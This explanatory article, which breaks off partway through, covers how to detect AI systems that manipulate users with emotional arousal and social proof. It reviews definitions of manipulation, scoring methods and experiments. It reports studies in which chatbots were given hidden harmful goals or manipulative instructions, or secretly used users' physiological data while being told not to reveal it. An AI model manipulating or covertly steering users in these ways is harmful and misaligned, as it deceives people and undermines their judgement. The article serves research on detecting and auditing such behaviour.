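# Detecting AI systems that manipulate users through emotional arousal and social proof

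## What manipulation, emotional arousal and social proof mean

AI manipulation is when an AI system changes what people believe or do by getting around their judgement. Researchers study it in chatbots, companion apps and the systems that rank social media feeds. They often find two methods, stirring a strong emotion (emotional arousal) and pointing out that other people already agree (social proof). Detection is hard mostly because neither method is manipulative in itself.

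Suppose a user asks an assistant about a sleep tablet that puts 90% of people who take it to sleep within 15 to 20 minutes and leaves 30% groggy for two or three hours the next morning. This fictional tablet and its figures come from a Google DeepMind experiment in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). One answer gives only these facts. A second adds a warning that every bad night does damage the user may never undo. A third instead adds that most people of the user's age already take the tablet.

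### Persuasion and its relatives

Persuasion is any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. All three answers are persuasion if the assistant wants the user to take the tablet. Without that aim, the plain answer is just information. Rational persuasion works through relevant facts and sound reasons. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening a person's reasoning. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) make roughly this distinction in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, but concede that it is hard to apply in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites solid evidence for exercise and also shames the client about their body.

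Deception means deliberately causing a false belief, and Akbulut and colleagues treat it as a special case of manipulation. The assistant deceives the user if it reports a majority that does not exist. It can also manipulate without deceiving, for instance by exploiting a fear the user already has. Coercion takes away a person's options without interfering with their reasoning. An employer's health app would coerce the user if it cancelled their insurance for refusing the tablet.

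Nudging changes how the options are laid out but keeps all of them open. An app that lists the tablet first is nudging. People disagree about whether nudges manipulate. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more often when told it has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% fatality rate, and a surgeon has to state the number one way or the other. Some defenders of nudging argue that because framing is unavoidable, choosing the frame on purpose is excusable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the counterexample of a passenger on a packed train, who can't avoid bumping into people but still may not deliberately bump a rival for a job out of the door.

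### Arousal, valence and surprise

Emotional arousal is how activated an emotion makes a person, from calm to agitated. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant the emotion is. The two can vary separately, since panic and elation are both high in arousal, while gloom and contentment are both low. The warning about permanent damage is meant to cause an unpleasant, agitated state. A promise that the user will wake up tomorrow feeling twenty again could be just as arousing, but pleasant. A tool that counts negative words measures valence, so it will miss that kind of promise. Scoring arousal in text is a separate problem.

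Surprise is how far something departs from what a person expected, so it depends on the reader as much as on the text. The grogginess figure would startle someone who thought the tablet had no side effects, but not a pharmacist.

### Social proof that informs and social proof that presses

Social proof means using what other people think or do as a reason to think or do the same. The psychologist Robert Cialdini popularized the term by listing it among his principles of influence. In 1955 Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished informational influence, where a person takes other people's views as evidence about the world, from normative influence, where a person conforms to meet other people's expectations. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the same decade, people judging the length of lines went along with a unanimous and obviously wrong group about a third of the time.

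The line about people of the user's age can influence a user in two ways. The user may infer that the tablet is probably tolerable, or may simply not want to be the odd one out. The wording sometimes determines which. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), a study of belief change in 1,035 people who asked a chatbot for everyday advice, gives sample sentences for a list of manipulative tactics. Its sample of a threat to status ends "you don't want to be left behind, do you?", which is open pressure. It defines a bandwagon appeal as pressure to conform, but its sample sentence only calls something a popular trend on social media, which puts no pressure on the user by itself.

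### Why a cue is not yet manipulation

A cue is a feature of a message, such as an appeal to fear or a claimed majority, that may influence the reader. Finding one does not establish manipulation, because fear can fit a real danger. If a tablet reacted badly with a user's heart medicine, an alarming answer would be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise says that graphic pictures of what smoking does are not obviously manipulative, even when they teach the viewer nothing new. El-Sayed and colleagues also hold that good deliberation takes relevant emotions into account.

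Researchers differ on whether a fear appeal must misrepresent the danger. Akbulut and colleagues count an appeal to fear only if it exaggerates a real danger or makes one up. Shen and colleagues' fear tactic covers highlighting a potential danger to induce fear that biases a decision, even if nothing is exaggerated. A truthful warning doesn't meet the first definition but might meet the second, so counts of "fear appeals" from two studies can include different kinds of sentences.

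A true majority can be good evidence about the tablet, for example if most people of the user's age tried it, had time to notice the side effects and kept taking it. It is very weak evidence if they all bought the tablet last week after seeing the same advertisement, and it is no evidence if the assistant made the majority up. The sentence reads the same in all three cases, so a detector given only the text cannot tell them apart.

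Checking for cues can also miss manipulation. Suppose the assistant knew ten facts about the tablet and, in the plain answer, gave only the two that would sell it. Some theories would count that answer as manipulation even though it contains no cue.

### Three rival definitions

Philosophers have not agreed on what makes an influence manipulative, and the choice decides which of the three answers a detector ought to flag.

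One camp defines manipulation as hidden influence. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, describe online manipulation as covert influence on a person's decisions that exploits weaknesses in how they decide. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) applies the idea to AI systems that steer a user toward an objective the user cannot see. The best argument for this view is that people can weigh, discount or resist an influence only if they notice it. The view also explains how the plain answer could be manipulative. If the assistant has a hidden goal, an aim it pursues without telling the user, such as earning a commission on each tablet, then a sober selection of facts may be the most manipulative answer of the three. However, the view has trouble accounting for guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure, which happen in the open. Some defenders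 reply that only the intention has to be hidden, but a teenager nagging for a new phone doesn't hide the intention either.

A second camp defines manipulation by its effect on a person's reasoning. This definition directly separates manipulation from rational persuasion, and it can include pressure that everybody can see. El-Sayed and colleagues borrow a distinction between influence that bypasses reason by working outside awareness and influence that counters it, as when someone consciously feels a fear and acts on it against their better judgement. But "bypassing" is hard to pin down, because read literally it covers little beyond hypnosis and subliminal messages, and read loosely it covers every non-rational influence, including dressing up for a job interview. Counting emotions as part of reason still leaves open which emotional appeals are manipulative.

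The most useful revision comes from the philosopher Robert Noggle, who proposed that manipulation is an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that govern them. An emotion falls short when it does not suit the situation. On this account, the warning about the tablet is manipulative if it produces more fear than the danger deserves.

The remaining option is to define manipulation by its harmful result. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) provides much of the best case for this approach. An AI system may have no intentions, but its designers have aims and its effects are often foreseeable, and either can substitute for intent. Harms too small to notice also add up, as when someone spends years of evenings scrolling. A definition based on harm works well for systems that nobody designed to manipulate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes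 a hypothetical algorithm that tries out notifications and layouts and keeps whatever raises engagement (measured activity such as clicks, replies or time spent). It could end up using tactics that we would call manipulative in a person, even though nobody chose them. Lawmakers also rely on harm in legal definitions.

Harm alone is a poor test of manipulation, though. A friend who uses guilt to stop someone returning to an abusive partner has manipulated them but helped them, and honest persuasion can end badly. As a compromise, the philosopher Anne Barnhill defines manipulation as influence that makes a person fall short of the standards for belief, desire or emotion in ways that are typically against their interests, or probably so in the circumstances.

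*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll et al., 2023) describes manipulation along four axes, without choosing among competing definitions: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Incentives matter most when intent is unclear. For example, a recommender system can have an incentive to make its users more predictable, since predictable users are easier to keep engaged.

The reason-based definition with Noggle's repair is probably the most workable of these for measurement. It counts open pressure as manipulation but excludes accurate warnings. However, it requires someone to judge how much fear a given danger warrants.

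### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two ways manipulation can hurt people. Process harm is damage to a person's ability to decide for themselves. Akbulut and colleagues argue that it occurs whenever a system manipulates someone, whether or not the attempt works. Outcome harm occurs when the person ends up believing or doing something bad for them.

The tablet example shows that process harm and bad outcomes can occur separately. A user who reads an exaggerated warning, ignores it and buys nothing has suffered process harm at most. A user who is frightened into buying the tablet and then sleeps better has suffered process harm but had a good outcome. A user who weighs an honest answer sensibly, takes the tablet and turns out to be allergic has had a bad outcome without being manipulated. El-Sayed and colleagues give a similar case, in which good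 reasons persuade someone to serve a child a nutritious meal that nobody knows the child is allergic to.

The philosopher Shlomo Cohen disputes that the process is harmful in itself. He argues that manipulation is not typically bad, because so much of it merely smooths over awkwardness between people. But he defines manipulation very broadly, and his examples differ greatly from an assistant trying to sell a tablet.

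Propensity, or how often a system produces manipulative cues, is the proxy for process harm. The proxy for outcome harm is efficacy, or how much interacting with the system changes people's beliefs or behaviour compared with a control. Efficacy does not measure harm directly, partly because researchers cannot ethically injure people in an experiment, which is why the supplements were fictitious. A person who changes their mind may also have been responding to a good argument.

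### What a detector may have to show

A full case that a system manipulates people has up to four parts.

1. The cue is present. Someone has to find the frightening warning in the text and establish that it overstates the danger.
2. Beliefs or behaviour changed. Researchers usually ask people to rate a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and call the difference the belief shift. They may also offer the tablet for sale and see who pays.
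3. The cue caused the change. People who read the warning have to move further than people who read the same facts without it.
4. The system tends to produce the cue. One screenshot proves that a frightening answer can happen. It leaves open whether 3 users in 1,000 get one or 300 do.

Evidence for one part is weak evidence for the others. Shen and colleagues stress that a conversation can be full of manipulative language without influencing anyone, and that subtle steering can influence people strongly without triggering a detector. Which parts matter depends on whether the complaint is about process harm, which requires showing the cue and the system's tendency to produce it, or outcome harm, which requires showing a change for the worse and proving what caused it.

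### The statistics in plain words

A control group is a set of people who go through the same experiment without the treatment being tested. Researchers assign people to groups at random, so that the groups are alike on average and a later difference probably comes from the treatment. What the experiment measures depends on the control. In the supplement experiment, the control group read cards with invented reviews that favoured one product. Comparing them with people who talked to the model measures how much more effect the conversation had than one-sided reading. To measure the effect of the frightening warning alone, the control group would have to receive the plain answer.

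An odds ratio compares how often something happens in two groups. Akbulut and colleagues looked at people whose first preference ran against the supplement the model was promoting. When the researchers had told the model to use manipulative cues, 271 of 492 people switched sides. In the control group 234 of 505 did. The odds of switching are the switchers divided by the rest:

$$\frac{271/221}{234/271} \approx \frac{1.23}{0.86} \approx 1.42$$

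A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, ran from 1.11 to 1.82, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. When the model had the same goal but no instruction to use the cues, the ratio was 0.79, with an interval from 0.62 to 1.02. That interval includes 1, so the data do not establish a difference.

An odds ratio of 1.42 means that the odds of switching were 42% higher, not that people were 42% more likely to switch. The shares who switched were 55% and 46%, a gap of nine percentage points. Confusing odds with likelihood is common. Shen and colleagues, for example, describe people as twice as likely to shift toward a harmful belief when the chatbot had a harmful hidden goal, but their odds ratio of 2.01 means that the odds doubled.

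Correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, from −1 (one rises as the other falls) through 0 (no consistent relation) to 1 (both rise together). In the same study, a language model's rating of how persuasive each conversation was had a correlation of 0.137 with the size of the belief shift. The square of that number, about 2%, is the share of variation the two have in common. A correlation also doesn't establish cause. Akbulut and colleagues found that appeals to fear were associated with less belief change on questions of public policy. The appeals may have backfired, or the model may have used them when users were already resisting.

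A standardised effect size makes results comparable across studies that use different scales. The most common one, Cohen's d, is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Shen and colleagues report a d of 0.148 for the change from before to after the conversation, although the average person moved 15.7 points out of 100. Both figures can be right because people moved in both directions, so their shifts partly cancelled out. If d was calculated with the standard deviation of the shifts, 22.4 points, the net movement was about 3 points.

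## Measuring emotional arousal and surprise in text

To show that the frightening answer about the sleep tablet is more arousing than the plain one, a researcher has to measure arousal. They could measure how agitated the wording sounds, how agitated the writer was, or how agitated the reader becomes. Manipulation affects the reader, but most tools score the wording because that takes far less work.

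### Averaging word scores

The simplest method uses a lexicon, a list that gives each word a score for arousal and valence. *NRC VAD Lexicon v2* (Mohammad, 2025) describes a list of 55,001 English words and phrases. About eight people rated the arousal of each new entry from −3 (calm, sluggish) to 3 (active, excited), and Mohammad averaged their ratings and rescaled them to run from −1 to 1. When he randomly split each entry's ratings into two halves, the average arousal scores from the two halves correlated at 0.98, so a new group of raters would probably produce nearly the same arousal scores.

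Mohammad told those raters to pick the answer that most English speakers would agree with, rather than report their own feelings. For an earlier list of about 14,000 words, the psychologists Warriner, Kuperman and Brysbaert asked people to rate how they felt while reading each word, in instructions reprinted in *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (2024). "Arousal" can therefore mean a shared association in one lexicon and a personal reaction in another.

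To score a whole message, researchers average over its words. *Language-based Valence and Arousal Expressions between the United States and China* (2024) uses this formula on social media posts:

$$A(m)=\sum_{w}\frac{n_w}{N}\,a_w$$

$n_w$ is how often word $w$ occurs in message $m$, $N$ is the number of words in the message, and $a_w$ is the word's arousal score. Unscored words can count as zero or be excluded from $N$. The example below excludes them.

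Take two versions of a warning: "Poor sleep can harm your memory" and "Terrible sleep will destroy your memory". Suppose the lexicon gives sleep −0.8, memory −0.2, poor −0.1, harm 0.5, terrible 0.6 and destroy 0.8. (These scores are invented to keep the sums easy.) The two averages are:

$$\frac{-0.1-0.8+0.5-0.2}{4}=-0.15\qquad\frac{0.6-0.8+0.8-0.2}{4}=0.10$$

The second version scores 0.25 higher, which is the right direction.

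### How negation, irony and topic mislead the score

Ordinary sentences can easily break this method. The table uses the same invented scores, plus a few more for the new words.

| Sentence | Score | What goes wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Terrible sleep will destroy your memory | 0.10 | |
| Terrible sleep will not destroy your memory | 0.10 | A reassurance scores the same as a threat |
| Another boring leaflet about sleep | −0.70 | |
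| Another thrilling leaflet about sleep (said with a sigh) | −0.13 | The writer is just as bored, but the score jumps |
| Call an ambulance for chest pain | 0.25 | Sound advice scores higher than the scare |

The last row matters most for detecting manipulation. Conversations about medicine, war and crime use words like "pain" and "attack", so a detector with a fixed threshold would mostly detect the topic. Words with several meanings cause a similar problem. Mohammad asked raters to consider each word's most common sense, which may be the wrong one for "shot" in a sentence about flu vaccination.

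Rating phrases as units helps a little. *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition* (2017) provides sentiment ratings, but not arousal ratings, for 1,586 phrases that combine a common word with a modifier such as "never", "might" or "very". Mohammad's list includes about 10,000 phrases, which cover some idioms, but a phrase list can't be used to detect a sigh.

Averaging also dilutes the effect of a short, highly arousing passage. If a 300-word answer has an average arousal score of −0.20 and ten of its words are replaced with a frightening ten-word sentence that averages 0.50, the overall average rises only to about −0.18. *Practical and Ethical Considerations* (2020), a guide to using emotion lexicons, suggests averaging the high-scoring and low-scoring words separately. For an audit, the share of high-arousal words or the score of the most arousing sentence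 would often be more useful than the overall average.

Both the guide and Mohammad recommend comparing large amounts of text and warn against judging a single sentence by the scores of its words. A lexicon could reasonably show that, over thousands of answers, an assistant uses 20% more high-arousal words when it is selling something, but not that one particular answer was a scare tactic.

### Human raters and trained models

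People can judge a whole sentence, including its negations and most of its irony, but they don't agree very well about arousal. In *DimStance*, Becker, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked five native speakers to rate each of 7,365 texts about politics or the environment, in five languages. They rated the valence and arousal that each text expressed towards its subject, on scales from 1 to 9. In English, a rater's arousal score was typically 2.2 points away from the average of the five, compared with 1.7 for valence. Raters also disagreed more about arousal than valence in German and Nigerian Pidgin, but there was little difference in Chinese and Swahili.

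If the English raters' errors are independent, the average of five ratings is still uncertain by about one point, so a half-point gap between two messages means very little without more raters or more messages. The lexicon's agreement of 0.98 is for single words such as "destroy" and does not carry over to paragraphs that contain them.

Topic affects human ratings too. In the English texts, average arousal was 7.10 for texts about clean energy and 6.03 for those about the US Environmental Protection Agency. Arousal also rose towards both ends of the valence scale, so very positive and very negative texts both scored high.

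Models trained on such ratings predict them fairly well. On the English test set, the best model in *DimStance*, a version of Llama 3.3 trained for the task, had a combined error for valence and arousal of 1.47 points. By the same measure, a single human rater was about 2.8 points from the panel's average. So the model probably predicts the panel's average better than one more rater would.

A researcher can ask a language model to score arousal without training it for the task. *NCL-BU at SemEval-2026 Task 3* (2026) prints a working prompt that defines the 1-to-9 scales and gives six scored examples. "Horrible product" has an arousal of 5.70, while a complaint that the staff were "so horrible to us" has 8.67, although a lexicon would find the same key word in both. The prompt comes from an entry to a competition in predicting valence and arousal, which drew 112 final submissions. The organisers'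 paper, *SemEval-2026 Task 3* (Yu, Becker and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the task remains hard, especially in languages with little training data.

A prompted model's accuracy depends on how the instruction is worded. When Becker and colleagues paraphrased one instruction three ways, Kimi K2's error was 2.8, 2.4 and 2.1 points. With 16 scored examples in the prompt, it was 1.64. The choice of paraphrase mattered more than the gap between prompting and training. Scores for two messages are therefore comparable only if both were produced with the same prompt.

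All of these models predict what an outside rater would perceive. Predicting what somebody actually felt is harder. *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga et al., 2026) describes a system tested on short texts in which US service workers said how they were feeling and then rated their own valence and arousal. It predicted arousal better than the systems from 24 other teams, but its correlation of 0.554 (0.667 for valence) explains only about 31% of the variation in arousal. Much of that success came from people the model already had earlier entries from, so it would probably do worse on strangers. The ratings also describe the writers' feelings, while manipulation depends on the readers' feelings, which are less directly connected to the text.

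### What readers report and what their bodies show

The direct approach is to ask readers how they feel, but the question draws attention to the emotion, and some people will not admit that a chatbot unsettled them. Researchers therefore sometimes record heart rate or pupil size as well. These signals respond to arousal, but also to light, movement and mental effort, and they do not distinguish fear from delight.

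In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave such signals to a chatbot that tried to change people's opinions. Each of 24 people wore a virtual-reality headset and held four conversations with the chatbot, which argued against one of their opinions. In half the conversations, the chatbot received their heart-rate and pupil data, either secretly or openly. When the sensing was secret, people rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7, compared with 2.33 without sensing. Among all conversations in which the person started with a clear opinion, attitudes moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 with sensing and 12 of 46 without.

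The sample is tiny, and the chatbot that received the sensing data was also told to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. The chatbot without sensing got neither the data nor the instruction, so the instruction alone could explain some of the effect. A preliminary test suggests that the instruction would not explain all of it. Judges saw emotional adaptation in 99.6% of comparisons when the model had both, and in 15.1% when it had only the instruction. Wei and colleagues do not claim that the chatbot read anyone's emotions correctly. They also told it not to mention the signals, so an auditor with only the transcript would have no direct sign that it was using them.

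### Surprisal and Bayesian surprise

A message can also grab attention by being unexpected. Surprisal measures how improbable a word was, given the words before it:

$$S(w)=-\log_2 P(w\mid\text{preceding words})$$

A word with a probability of 1 in 2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰. Language models already calculate these probabilities, so a researcher can score any text with almost no extra computation.

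Bayesian surprise measures how far a message changes what somebody believes. It is the divergence between the probabilities a person assigns after the message, $Q$, and those they assigned before it, $P$:

$$D(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_i Q_i\log_2\frac{Q_i}{P_i}$$

Say a user thinks it equally likely that the tablet does or does not cause grogginess. After reading the answer, they are 90% sure that it does. The Bayesian surprise is

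$$0.9\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.5}\approx 0.76-0.23=0.53\text{ bits}.$$

The reverse shift, from 90/10 to 50/50, gives about 0.74 bits. Both shifts move belief by 40 points, but losing a near-certainty counts as more surprising than gaining one.

Text can score high on one measure and low on the other. A typo may have very high surprisal but teach the reader nothing. "It leaves 30% of people groggy" uses ordinary words in an ordinary order, yet it might overturn a user's view of the tablet. Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi, who proposed Bayesian surprise as a measure of attention, found that it helped predict where people looked while watching videos. Bayesian surprise is more relevant to persuasive text than surprisal is, but measuring it requires asking people about their beliefs before and after reading. It also doesn't show whether a change in belief was justified, since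 an honest warning about a side effect the user didn't know about should produce a lot of Bayesian surprise too.

### Why a model's surprisal is not a reader's surprise

According to research reviewed in *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026), model surprisal predicts how long people spend on words in eleven languages, and reading time in English rises linearly with surprisal across more than 2.2 million measurements.

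Early studies found that better language models tracked readers more closely, but the trend has since reversed. The likely reason, discussed in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026), is that large models predict rare words too well. A model trained on many drug leaflets will expect "somnolence" where most patients would stumble. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) argues that models resembling simple counts of short word sequences fit reading times best. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) reports the same problem with brain scans.

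Language models' surprisal is also too low for sentences that mislead readers. In "The horse raced past the barn fell", most people reach "fell" and have to go back and start again. Researchers can estimate how many milliseconds each bit of surprisal adds to reading time in ordinary sentences, then apply that rate to the misleading ones. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) uses this method to investigate why the models' surprisal is too low.

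Surprisal is nearly useless for detecting shock tactics, because even if it predicted reading time perfectly, it wouldn't measure emotional shock. Slowing down at an odd word is a different experience from learning that your medicine is dangerous. Expectations also differ from person to person, so no single surprisal score can match every reader. Surprisal is useful for checking that two versions of a message are about equally predictable in their wording.

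### Comparing a message with a neutral rewrite

Most of the trouble with arousal scores comes from treating them as absolute. A better approach is to compare each message with a neutral rewrite that keeps its facts:

$$\text{excess arousal}=A(\text{original})-A(\text{neutral rewrite})$$

Suppose an assistant warns a user that a tablet could stop their heart if they take it with their current medicine. A neutral version of the warning would still be frightening because it has to mention the same danger. Subtracting its arousal score from the original's removes the effects of the topic and the facts, leaving the effect of the assistant's phrasing.

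"Terrible sleep will destroy your memory" is more emotional than "Poor sleep can harm your memory", but it also makes a stronger claim. If the rewriter keeps "will destroy", both versions contain the exaggeration, so comparing them won't reveal it. If the rewriter softens it, the two versions no longer state the same facts. Evaluators should therefore check the claims first, record false or inflated ones separately, and compare tone using only the accurate claims.

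Language models can do the rewriting. Peng and Yang's (2025) review of language models in communication research, *Recalibrating the Compass*, lists control over emotional tone as one of the main advantages of using them to write experimental messages. In *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, Chen and Eger (2025) had crowdworkers compare 50 GPT-4o rewrites with the originals. The average rating for similarity of content was 4.5 out of 5, where 4 meant the same claims with minor differences. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) tested eight models at adding emotion to flawed arguments, and the rewrites kept the original flaw in 89% of cases. People should therefore check the rewrites, especially when the differences under study are small.

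Comparing a text with a neutral rewrite does not correct for a bad scoring method. For example, the neutral form of "Terrible sleep will not destroy your memory" is "Poor sleep will not harm your memory". The word-averaging formula again gives an excess of 0.25, even though the original sentence is a reassurance. Trained models or human raters are a safer choice.

The extra emotion is sometimes warranted. Chen, Greschner and colleagues point out that fear is justified if the house is burning, and a flat announcement of the fire would be a poor one. Someone still has to judge how much emotion the facts warrant, but they can look at specific added words instead of a whole message. The comparison cannot catch an assistant that leaves out eight of ten relevant facts, because the rewrite would leave out the same eight.

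An experiment can use the same pair of texts, with the neutral version as the control. A factorial design can test several cues at once.

### Whether emotional wording persuades

Chen and Eger ran a version of that experiment on people's judgements of arguments. They collected 250 pairs of arguments, 50 from each of five sources: two sets of UK parliamentary debates, German parliamentary debates, an English online debating site, and German arguments written for earlier research. Both arguments in a pair took the same side on the same topic, but only one was emotional. GPT-4o then toned down the emotional argument and added emotion to the plain one. Each pair therefore produced four pairings: the original, two with one argument changed, and one with both changed.

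Five people judged which argument in each pairing was more convincing and which evoked stronger emotions in them, with ties allowed. Their answers confirmed that the rewrites had changed the emotional intensity as intended. Chen and Eger then counted how often the convincingness ranking differed from that of the original pair.

The share of rankings that stayed the same ranged from roughly 54% to 62% across the collections. Where rankings changed, the results depended on the kind of argument.

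| Collection | What happened when the ranking changed |
| --- | --- |
| Parliamentary debates (three sets) | More emotion helped more often than it hurt, by about 8 percentage points on average |
| English debating site | It helped and hurt about equally often, roughly 18% each |
| German arguments on health, law, finance and politics | It hurt in 30% of cases and helped in 14% |

Emotion helped more often than it hurt, but the German arguments are a large exception. Chen and Eger suggest that their topics called for factual evidence, which makes emotional language distracting or suspicious. If so, emotional language may also be less persuasive to a user asking about medication, although nobody in the study was making a medical decision.

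An argument counted as "unaffected" could still have become somewhat more convincing without overtaking its rival. People who compare the same two texts twice do not always give the same answer, so some of the changes in ranking are probably noise. The gap between the rates of helping and hurting is more trustworthy than either rate alone. The study measured how convincing people found an argument, not whether they changed their minds.

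Other evidence is mixed. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites two studies in which emotionally framed AI messages seemed to persuade people less than reasoned ones. Peng and Yang cite two others as showing that emotionally charged political messages persuade more. However, those studies tested propaganda articles and politically biased chatbots, and neither compared emotional and neutral versions of the same message, so they are weak evidence about emotion's effect.

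Language models are poor substitutes for human readers. Chen and Eger gave the same comparisons to 11 models. Most resembled people in the aggregate, with rankings that usually stayed the same, but they predicted individual human judgements little better than chance. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) found only slight agreement between models and people about which arguments change minds. People responded more to novel content, and the models gave too little weight to emotional appeals. An auditor who relied on simulated readers could therefore underestimate the effects of emotion and novelty.

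### Emotional framing and bad reasoning

An emotional message might weaken someone's reasoning without convincing them of anything. To test this, Chen, Greschner and colleagues took 200 short fallacious arguments of five types, such as the argument that ferrets make wonderful pets because more and more people keep them. They had four language models write 800 emotional versions. In each version, the model tried to evoke one of six emotions by adding a personal story, adding vivid imagery, or substituting loaded words.

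Three native English speakers with higher education judged each argument. They named the emotion they felt most strongly, picked the type of fallacy or "none", and rated how convincing the argument was from 1 to 5.

Readers labelled about 91% of the original arguments as fallacious, but only about 86% of the emotional ones. They were also worse at naming the type of fallacy in the emotional arguments. The study measures this with F1, which combines how many fallacies of a type readers catch with how often they are right when they name that type. A perfect score is 1. F1 fell from 0.563 to about 0.48, a relative drop of 14.5%. The lowest score, 0.380, came from loaded words written by the model Qwen3-32B.

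Yet the emotional versions were only 0.04 standard deviations more convincing. This may be partly because the ratings had little room to vary. The average was 1.67 out of 5, and 59% of all ratings were the lowest possible. Taken at face value, the results show process harm with almost no outcome harm, since readers reasoned worse but did not believe much more.

Two problems cast doubt on the size of the effect. The study tested readers only on fallacious arguments, as Chen, Greschner and colleagues acknowledge, so it is impossible to tell whether emotion made readers worse at separating good reasoning from bad or just more lenient toward all arguments. Some rewrites may also have damaged the fallacy, so that readers were marked wrong for correct answers. The team excluded the rewriting strategy that did this most often, so the rate in the main study was probably below one in nine, but even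 a few such cases matter when the drop is only 14.5%.

The emotional measurements are even less reliable. When crowdworkers rated the emotional appeal of a sample of rewrites before the main study, their scores correlated at only 0.20. Two student raters later reached similar conclusions on average, scoring the rewrites at 2.41 and the originals at 2.08. The rewrites were therefore probably more emotional as a group, but a score for any single argument would be mostly noise. The models also missed their target emotion in 74% of cases in that sample. In the main study, readers reported feeling any emotion in just over half of their answers.

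Readers who reported fear did worst at identifying fallacies (an F1 of 0.283), those who reported enjoyment did best (0.528), and those who reported no emotion were in between (0.437). The researchers did not assign these emotions, so the results don't establish that fear impairs judgement. People who miss the flaw in an argument may instead be more likely to find it frightening.

### Arousal, novelty and sharing

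Much of the popular belief in the power of arousal comes from research on what people share. In the best-known study, published in 2012, Jonah Berger and Katherine Milkman examined nearly 7,000 *New York Times* articles and found that those evoking awe, anger or anxiety were more likely to make the newspaper's most-emailed list, while sad articles were less likely to. They argued that arousal explained the pattern, since sadness is unpleasant but low in arousal.

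In 2023, Claire Robertson and colleagues analysed thousands of randomised headline tests from the website Upworthy. Negative words raised the click rate. Words linked to sadness also raised it, while words linked to fear lowered it, which is nearly the reverse of what an arousal theory predicts, although clicking on a story is not the same as emailing it to a friend. Correlations in sharing data can mislead. After a 2017 study reported that moral and emotional words made tweets spread further, Jason Burton, Nicole Cruz and Ulrike Hahn found inconsistent results in other datasets. They also showed that the same kind of analysis could support an absurd theory that tweets spread because they contain the letters X, Y and Z.

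The usual reference for novelty is a 2018 study by Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral. They traced about 126,000 retweet chains of true and false rumours on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. False rumours were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true rumours. They also differed more from what users had seen in the previous 60 days, and drew replies with more words expressing surprise and disgust. The researchers proposed that novelty drives the spread of false news, but did not vary novelty in an experiment.

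In 2021 Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander reanalysed the data and found that true and false rumours that had reached the same number of people spread almost equally deep and fast. False rumours did reach more people, but they had no distinctive way of spreading that a detector could look for. The data also covered only rumours that fact-checkers had chosen to investigate, which are hardly typical of everything people read. In a 2020 study of COVID-19 posts on five platforms, Matteo Cinelli and colleagues found no difference in spreading patterns between reliable and questionable sources.

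None of these studies measured belief, and people share things they do not believe. In a 2021 experiment by Gordon Pennycook and colleagues, about 16% of Republicans judged a false headline about migrants with suicide vests to be accurate, but 51% said they would consider sharing it. Emotion may also affect belief. In a 2020 study by Cameron Martel, Pennycook and David Rand, people told to rely on their emotions found false headlines more believable than people told to rely on reason did. Researchers have to measure this effect by asking people what they believe, because retweet counts include people who shared a post only because it amused them.

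## Measuring claims that other people agree

Social proof is easier to find in a text than arousal. In the third answer about the sleep tablet, the assistant adds that most people of the user's age already take it, and a search for phrases like "most people" would find that line. It is harder to check whether that majority exists and whether knowing about it is useful to the user.

### Forms of social proof

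AI output can contain social proof in at least five forms, which call for different checks.

| Form | Example | What an auditor has to find out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claimed majority | "Most people your age already take it" | Whether any survey or sales record supports the figure |
| Popularity count | "40,000 sold this month" | Whether the count is real, and whether the buyers were just following each other |
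| Testimonial | "Maria, 52, finally sleeps through the night" | Whether Maria exists, and how typical she is |
| "People like you" | "People like you usually prefer the stronger dose" | What "like you" means, and what the assistant knows about such people |
| Several agents or accounts agreeing | Five chatbots in a group chat all recommend the tablet | How many separate judgements lie behind the five messages |

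Agreement among agents is the easiest form of social proof to miss, because no message has to mention a majority. If five chatbots each recommend the same tablet in their own words, a detector that processes one message at a time will treat each as an ordinary recommendation. An auditor therefore needs the whole conversation or comment thread, and ideally a record of which system wrote each message.

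Testimonials can be genuine and still mislead. If 10,000 people tried the tablet and the assistant quotes the three happiest, the user learns almost nothing about how likely they are to be happy with it.

### Checking a claim step by step

An auditor can check the line about people of the user's age in five steps.

1. Extract the claim. The auditor restates it as something that could be true or false: "More than half of people in their fifties currently take this tablet." Some lines, such as "everyone is talking about it", are too vague to restate. The auditor should record these as uncheckable instead of dropping them.
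2. Look for its source. The support might be in the response, in a document the assistant retrieved, or in public data. A link doesn't count until someone has opened it and found the figure.
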